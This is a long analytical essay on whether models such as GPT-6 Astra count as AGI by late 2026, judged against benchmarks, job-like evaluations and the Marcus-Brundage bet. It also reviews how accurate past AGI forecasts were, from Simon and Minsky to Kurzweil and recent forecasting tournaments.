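Brockman's argument is mainly about Astra's ability to use a computer by reading the screen and operating the mouse and keyboard. Previously, programmers had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted an AI to use, and many programs had no way to connect. A model that can use any program a person can use has, in principle, access to nearly all office work. Brockman also told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the single moment he once expected.

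This is a good argument about breadth, but a model can be able to open every program without being good at every job. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Astra is much faster, but its score is only about seven points higher, and it is hard to see a threshold for AGI between the two scores.

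Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AI crossed the AGI threshold years ago. Language models learn only to predict the next word, but he argues that doing this well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters language gains a much wider range of abilities. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task. Musser objects that people with brain damage can lose their language and still do math or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't as cleanly separated in these models as they are in people, and that a model can use other software where it is weak. If AGI means only having a wide range of abilities, he is probably right, in which case the launch of Astra did not mark its arrival.

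The research firm Forrester also concluded that AGI has arrived, but it used different criteria, which it had published in August 2025. It had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools, and had forecast that the first of four stages would arrive between 2026 and 2030. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Astra meets the tool-building criterion but only just meets the learning one, because it forgets what it has learned when a session ends. Astra is weakest at collaboration, since it can clarify a goal through conversation but can't adapt to a colleague's preferences over months.

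Forrester deserves credit for writing its criteria down first. But its stage one requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain" and under close supervision. Most people would call that a capable assistant, and it is hard to reconcile with Forrester's own definition, which says "across domains".

Mathematics provides the most impressive evidence. In August OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open problems, one of them open since 1999, and it published 249 pages of manuscript along with proofs that a computer can check step by step. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The problem is one of the most famous in mathematics, and hardly any human expert could have hoped to solve it. The AGI Society points out that an internal model stronger than Astra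 found the proof, and that Astra then formalized and verified it. The result is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI can build than of what Astra can do. An argument for generality must show that one system has many abilities, and it is easy to mistakenly credit one system with the best results of several.

### The case that it hasn't

Marcus was more impressed than his reputation would suggest. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the model a genuine advance and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of unfamiliar situations, an approach he had urged for nearly a decade. He doubted that this ability was robust and expected the model to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. He also noted that OpenAI had given early access to enthusiasts but not to skeptics. Marcus called Huang's announcement a corporate takeover of a scientific question.

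Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is an odd argument against AGI, because Goertzel is an accomplished AI researcher and a machine that could do everything he can do would pass most definitions. He presumably means that Astra does nothing new. AI's work in mathematics in 2026 makes that harder to say of AI in general, though not yet of Astra.

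Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how the models learn. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and have read far less, yet learn and reason better. This is close to François Chollet's view that intelligence is efficient learning. The objection is practical as well as philosophical, because a system that needs enormous amounts of training data may do badly where such data is scarce. If a model does the work, though, employers won't care how much it has read.

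Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thinks the question can't be settled yet, because no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against. She is right that no single verdict is possible, but the models can still be judged against each of several definitions.

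### What the puzzle scores measure

The AGI Society tried something like this by comparing Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed. Many of the comparisons rest on little evidence. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. It concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

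The result that drew most attention was on ARC-AGI-3, in which a player enters an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions and must work out the goal and the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's tests of the model in two setups. In the standard setup, every company's model keeps only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, Astra also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and software condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one.

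The setup affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes this as evidence that the surrounding software accounts for much of the result. TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapted setup with the 7.8% that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard one. When both used the standard setup, Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol.

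Before Astra came out, OpenAI had argued for the adapted setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level in the standard setup, while Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI's complaint seems reasonable, because a person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The adapted setup is therefore probably fairer for comparing models with people, though the standard setup is fairer for comparing companies. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed in the standard setup.

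In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level, so the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games.

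Later models did better. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That score was in the adapted setup. In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize's results, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's review of that model.

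When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it repeated this about Astra. The score is strong evidence that these models can do more than repeat what they have seen. But the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and real work often has neither, so the score doesn't show much about whether the models can run a department.

### Mathematics, office work, long tasks and robots

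OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems. When that tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). The rise took little more than a year, but strength in one field doesn't carry over evenly to others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down by field an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

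Scores are lower on tasks that are more like a job. The AGI Society lists 59.3% for Astra on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, both from OpenAI's own announcement.

Epoch AI ran the most realistic trial using its own work. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded them as they would a colleague. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met about 65% of the requirements. That is a big improvement on February, when an Epoch researcher tried to hand over his own tasks and the AI failed all of them. But someone would still have to find what the models missed, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate Epoch.

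The models released in November didn't change the answer. Hong (2026) tested them and four others in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Epoch is a small research organization and so a narrow sample of the economy, but its work should suit the models because educated people do it on computers.

Results are similarly uneven on a wider test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 professional tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The test leaves out fields such as government and real estate because its makers want to measure where the best models will be worth paying for. That aim makes sense for an investor, but it makes the test a poor sample of "most economically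 valuable work".

Some of the remaining failures involve poor judgment. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a user who was changing careers asked for a job-search website. The previous model worked for 13 minutes and delivered one, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the user was moving into, as a good colleague would. Two months later, Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra solved extremely hard problems but often misunderstood what the user wanted. Huxiu also mentions a small San Francisco shop run by an AI, which fell behind on rent, approved leave indiscriminately, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Human shopkeepers lose money too, but an AI that can't yet keep a shop open is some way from being able to do most paid work.

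METR's time horizons are often quoted in this argument and are easy to misread. The hours are how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks, not how long the model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why a model with an eight-hour horizon wouldn't automate every job. Most of the tasks come from software and related fields, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than the regular staff.

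A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At an 80% success rate, the record in May was still only about three hours. Huxiu gives GPT-6 Astra horizons of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, but these figures look like an older model's and are better not relied on. The first matches Opus 4.6, and the second would put Astra well behind a model released months earlier.

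Equal proportional gains in the time horizon can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

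By the spring, the best models were nearly too capable for the test, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities in its title were also getting harder to measure. The new round included much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one, models had to design evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

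METR (2026) found the same pattern when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. The model was a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but METR thought it probably could not fully automate AI research. Marcus had predicted in September that Astra would do best where answers can be checked, and so far that seems to hold for the models in general.

Physical skills are further behind, though they are improving quickly. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, where the previous record was 20%. That is a large gain for a general-purpose model, but the model still fails more than half the time.

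### The ten Marcus-Brundage tasks

Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

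Marcus and Brundage write in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success at eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks exclude robotics. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten entirely separate systems wouldn't count. A panel will judge which tasks are feasible with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. It hasn't ruled on any of them, so the last column below is only an estimate.

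| Task | Evidence by December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters | None of the tests above involves films | Unclear |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | GPT-5 already had full marks for reading and writing on the ten-domain scale | Probably |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | GPT-5 earned no points for avoiding invented facts; newer models do better | Unclear |
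| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | ARC-AGI-3; the best models also win over 90% of runs of *Slay the Spire* at its basic difficulty | Probably, for turn-based games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | GPT-6.2 Astra leads on a test that includes legal work, but with no guarantee against invention | Unclear |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | GPT-6.2 Astra does badly at software engineering on GDPx | Not shown |
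| Write Pulitzer-caliber books almost unaided | No comparable work | No |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays almost unaided | A short video by Fable 5.2 that one reviewer thought expert-level | No |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries almost unaided | The Navier–Stokes solution | Arguably |
| Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Astra formalized the Navier–Stokes proof; the bet requires 20 papers out of 20 | Probably |

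A generous judge could therefore credit three or four tasks. In September, Marcus credited none, as far as he knew, according to a post that gleem quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. He had earlier forecast that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. If the books and the screenplays both fail, Brundage needs all of the other eight, including the bug-free code.

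Forrester objects that several of these tasks describe superintelligence, and it has a point. Very few people write Pulitzer-caliber books, and nobody does that and also makes Nobel-caliber discoveries and writes Oscar-caliber screenplays. Almost anyone would accept that a machine was AGI if it passed the bet's test. But a machine that failed could still match an educated adult, so Marcus can't use the list alone to show that Astra isn't AGI.

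### Four thresholds, four answers

At the lowest threshold, which asks only whether a system is general, Agüera y Arcas is right, and the models of 2026 pass easily.

The definition based on an educated adult is the hardest to decide. Nobody has published scores for Astra or Fable on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, where GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. Brockman thinks it doesn't matter whether a system remembers by changing itself or by writing notes, and he says notes have worked far better than anyone expected. If notes count, today's models may be near the threshold. The fair test would be whether a model with a month of notes does a job as well as a person who has been in that job for a month. Forrester's view that the learning "dies with the run" and the models' failure to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee both suggest that today's models haven't reached the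 threshold yet.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, uses a somewhat higher standard. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he asks whether an AI is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and answers "almost". He finds that the model falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, though he no longer sees mainly simple errors or invented facts. He also says that using a computer is only one part of most jobs, so even fully meeting this standard wouldn't mean that AI could do most paid work.

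These answers settle some of the dates for now. Kurzweil's forecast hasn't come true early, since even his easier definition requires AI to do any cognitive task an educated person can. Musk said in January that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, that is true in some branches of mathematics but not in every kind of intellectual work. Altman could still declare his forecast correct, because he promised only a system that he would call AGI.

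| Threshold | Evidence in favor | Evidence against | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General at all | One model can write, program, do mathematics, use a computer and learn unfamiliar games | Physical skills lag behind | Yes, and arguably since 2023 |
| Educated adult | Far above most adults in mathematics; fewer moves than the human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 | No lasting memory beyond notes; GPT-6.2 Astra often misunderstands what users want | Not quite, though close if notes count as memory |
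| Most paid work | About 65% of the requirements on Epoch AI's tasks; top scores in several professions | No model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee; 41% on a robotics test; poor judgment in open-ended work | No |
| Best expert in every field | The Navier–Stokes solution; 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath | No useful evaluations designed for METR; weaker than people at grading philosophical arguments; no prize-caliber books | No |

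## How far past predictions about AI came true

Most of the dates in the forecasts of 2026 are still to come, but people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their deadlines have passed. The most famous early forecasts were decades too early, while in recent years some careful forecasters have underestimated progress.

### Simon, Minsky and the early optimists

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". The forecast failed, though sources disagree on whether its deadline was 1980 or 1985. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions dates the sentence to 1965, while Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, dates it to 1960.

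Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be "technologically" able to do every job. He treated what they would do "economically" as a separate question, and in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI. But Simon was talking about comparative advantage, the principle that each party does the work at which it is relatively best. Machines able to do every job could still leave some to people, because the machines would be more valuable in other jobs.

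In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty.

The best-known failed prediction dates from 1970, when Marvin Minsky of MIT supposedly told Life magazine that there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest. The machine described in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) would also play office politics, tell jokes, and reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself. Darrach reports that other researchers thought this was a little optimistic and wanted to allow 15 years.

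Minsky denied making the statement and wrote a long rebuttal, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Darrach's article calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot rolling briskly from room to room at Stanford. Bert Raphael, who worked on that robot, said the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything to him. The Archive lists the quotation without Minsky's denial.

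Minsky's own writing is a safer basis for judging him. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, that forecast failed in 1997, which is much less embarrassing than a forecast that failed in 1978.

I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, made more careful predictions, but they were no more accurate. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 13 and 30 years, if it came within a century at all. In 1962 he predicted that the explosion of progress that would follow would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given eight years before.

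Simon and Minsky were more optimistic than most of their field. In 1972 researchers asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Computers had not reached that level by 2022, so only the last group was right. The survey is less well known than Simon's and Minsky's predictions, which people still quote.

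AI researchers also learned from their mistakes. According to Muehlhauser, the excitement about AI in the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs, and a later search found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published from 1971 to 1992.

### A database of 95 dates

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) used 257 predictions about AI, dating back to 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected them for the Singularity Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI.

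Stuart Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. If it gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "between 2020 and 2041" became 2030. If it gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group he used the median answer. Some people had given dates only for superintelligence, or only for AI slightly below human level. He used those dates unchanged because the database had about as many of one as of the other. For phrases like "during this century", he had to judge whether the speaker meant a range or a deadline.

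Predictions often put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Of those that Armstrong and Sotala classified, 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%) fell in that range. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. One popular explanation is self-interest, since a researcher who says "twenty years" makes the work sound relevant but will probably have retired before anyone can check.

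Someone who thinks AI has a steady 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year can honestly predict "twenty years" every year, since the chance of it arriving within the next twenty years is always about 50%. The cluster of twenty-year predictions therefore doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest, but it does prove that many of them were wrong, because AI can't have been twenty years away in both 1960 and 2000.

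Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, named after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau, which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases. In only 12 of these (22%) did the predicted date fall within five years of the person's expected death. About ten would fall there by chance if the gaps were spread evenly over the thirty years on either side, so the data give the law almost no support, though they don't rule out the looser idea that people prefer dates they will live to see. Without a general pattern to rely on, anyone who suspects that Kurzweil's hope of living long enough has shaped his date needs evidence about Kurzweil himself.

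Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions look like everyone else's, was a mistake. Writing for AI Impacts, Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. They had apparently used the "expert authority" column, which recorded how someone had arrived at a date. An expert who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and an amateur who relied on experts could count as an expert. Ben Goertzel was classed as a non-expert and Brad Darrach, the Life journalist, as an expert. Kurzweil was in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

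Armstrong then compared four groups by occupation:

| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The table can't show which group was most accurate, because human-level AI had not yet arrived.

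The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from the collection and found that 46 came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from a series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the forecasts worked for an institute with ties to the futurist circle, and another search might have found a different pattern.

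Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument still holds despite the error in the spreadsheet. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day, but people who forecast AGI do it once or twice in a career and may never find out.

### Kurzweil's 147 predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book describes the world of 2009, 2019 and 2029 in enough detail for others to check his predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. His well-known 86% accuracy figure combines the first two grades.

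By "essentially correct" Kurzweil mostly means a year or two late. He defends this with the example of a film he made, in which a computer fails Kapor's test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil concedes that Kapor would win the money, but says his own vision of the future would still be essentially correct. That is a fair reply to critics who think he is wrong by a century. It is less useful to someone who needs to know whether AGI will arrive by 2029 or four years later, because Kurzweil would claim success in both cases.

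Kurzweil's leniency about dates explains little of the 86%, because counting all 12 late predictions as wrong still leaves 78%. How he interpreted his own predictions matters more. He counted cameras and music players as computers to support his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard. For his prediction that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewelry, he cited a travel jacket with 18 pockets. He included the printer on the desk among the dozen computers that people would typically have "on and around their bodies". Each reading is arguable, but he resolved nearly all the doubts in his own favor.

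For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong recruited nine volunteers to grade the same book. He divided its forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, which the volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, organized through the website Youtopia, gave harsher ratings. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who judged about half of the statements plainly false.

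| Grader | Predictions | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% correct or essentially correct | 2% (another 12% partly correct) |
| Nine volunteers, in Armstrong | 172 for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true | 46% false or weakly false |
| Youtopia volunteers, in Armstrong | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | About 24% | About 65% |
| Luu | A list on Wikipedia, various years | 7% | No figure given |

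The lowest figure comes from the engineer Dan Luu, who graded a list that Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86%.

Some of the disagreement comes from how people count. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. That is one success out of two if the halves are scored separately, but a failure if they are scored together. The volunteers may also not have known about every new product in 2009, which would have lowered Kurzweil's score. But two independent groups put him below 50%, and unfamiliarity with new products is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points or more.

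Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own accuracy. This seems right. Many of Kurzweil's predictions were specific, and most people writing in 1999 would surely have done worse, though nobody measured how much worse.

### What gadgets say about AGI

Even if the 86% figure were correct, it would be weak evidence about AGI. Many of the predictions followed from a single one, that chips would get smaller and cheaper. A forecaster who was right about that would also be right about lighter laptops, memory with no moving parts and portable computers outselling desktops, and each would count as a separate success.

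Engineers in 1999 already knew how to build a portable computer and only had to improve it. Armstrong and Sotala call this kind of progress "grind" and contrast it with "insight", which requires a new idea. People can often predict grind from a trend line. Forecasting AGI from cheap computing works only if AGI requires no new insight, and AI Impacts found that Kurzweil never measured how fast software was progressing.

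Kurzweil has done badly where the trend was weaker than he thought. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year within a decade. Luu puts the actual annual gain then at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and finds that Kurzweil habitually rounds such numbers up.

Kurzweil's forecast of the hardware needed for AGI was also too early. In 1999 he expected a $1,000 computer to match the human brain's computing power by 2019. By his later figures, $1,000 bought less than 1% of that power in 2023.

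Two parts of Kurzweil's record support him. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did it in 1997, so he succeeded where Simon had failed. One reader of Armstrong's post also noticed that Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 were much better on software than on hardware and biology. By then people used live speech transcription and machine translation, and neural networks were in wide use, which few would have believed in 1999. These software forecasts are better evidence for his 2029 forecast than his correct predictions about laptops. But each of those programs had only one skill, and the 2029 forecast is about a machine that has all of them.

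Kurzweil at least has a model that others can inspect. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh studied five famous AI predictions, including those in Kurzweil's 1999 book, and concluded that models generally do better than expert judgment alone.

### When careful forecasters expected too little

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that level that month, scoring 35 out of 42 points.

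The institute had put 172 questions to 169 people. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scores the first 38 to be settled. Four of them were about AI's results in mathematics and on other tests, and the forecasters were too cautious on every one:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
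|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four events were closely related. All of them depended on how quickly language models would improve, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to be wrong about all four. Treating the events as unrelated would therefore overstate how unlikely the combination was, putting it at 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. Kurzweil's many correct predictions about small computers were related in a similar way, since being right about one trend made him likely to be right about all of them.

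The forecasters were too optimistic about some climate technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot.

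Experts have underestimated AI in mathematics since then too. In August and September 2025, for Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Bazir reports that they gave it a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If the chance was the same each year, 20% by the end of 2030 means about 4% in the first year. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

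One-year forecasts have been more accurate. In the survey of predictions for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecaster expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

These errors should count for more than Kurzweil's correct predictions about gadgets, because solving new mathematical problems has more to do with general intelligence than keyboards and jewelry do. But the errors don't prove that the same panels' AGI forecasts are decades too late, since AI has improved fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

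### Scoring one forecast

Musk said in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around" the end of 2025, but it wasn't. How much that should count against him depends on how likely he meant by "probably".

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

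Suppose that "probably" meant 70%. Musk's score is then (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Compare him with two imaginary forecasters who gave the same event 20% and 5%:

| Forecast | Score, since it didn't happen | Score if it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Musk scored 0.49, which is worse than a coin toss would have scored. But a forecaster whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time also scores 0.49 on the other 30%.

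The two skeptics are even harder to tell apart. The one who said 5% thought failure 95% likely, and the one who said 20% thought it 80% likely. An observer who began with no preference between them should, after seeing the prediction fail, favor the 5% forecaster by only 54% to 46%. In the same comparison with Musk's 70%, the observer should favor the 5% forecaster by 76% to 24%. If ten unrelated predictions of this kind all failed, the observer should favor the 5% forecaster over the 20% forecaster by 85% to 15%.

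Predictions about AI are usually related. Musk said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans by July 2025, and later that it would be smarter than any single human by the end of that year. Because the later forecast failed, the earlier one had to be false too, so the two failures should count as little more than one.

Careful forecasters can score badly on a single question. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad gives them a score of 0.95, almost twice as bad as Musk's 0.49. Two events are too few to show that Musk is the better forecaster.

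Musk's score depends heavily on the assumption that "probably" meant 70%. He would score 0.26 if it meant 51% and 0.81 if it meant 90%. Altman gave no probability for his statement about the end of 2026, so it can't be scored. Kurzweil thinks AGI by 2029 is more likely than not, so he will score below 0.25 if he is right and above 0.25 if he is wrong.

### Whether the builders know better

People who build AI tend to expect AGI sooner than others do. In Armstrong's corrected table, AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years ahead. The heads of today's laboratories also expect it decades sooner than the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Working in industry doesn't seem to explain this by itself, since the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic difference among the panel's industry professionals, computer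 scientists, economists and policy specialists.

The AGI researchers in the 2012 database forecast early dates when there was little money in the subject. Selection explains those dates better than money does, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to spend a career on it, whatever the pay. Money may have influenced other forecasts. The Economist, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that the boldest were sometimes partly advertising, and OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft gave the word AGI financial consequences.

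The builders also have inside knowledge of unreleased models, failed experiments, training plans and chip orders. Luu's review suggests that such knowledge helps. The futurists who applied one big idea to every subject did badly. The better forecasters included Steve Yegge, who worked at Amazon and Google and got about half his predictions right, and the leaders of Microsoft in its early decades. All of them knew their subject deeply and saw a great deal of information through their companies. Microsoft's leaders were right even though they had a large financial interest in the future of software. Luu warns, however, that he picked these examples from memory because they had done well.

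The tournament offers a cleaner comparison because the institute chose the questions in advance. The experts gave all four AI results a higher probability than the superforecasters did, on average two and a half times as high. Knowledge of the field helped in these forecasts, which covered a period of up to three years.

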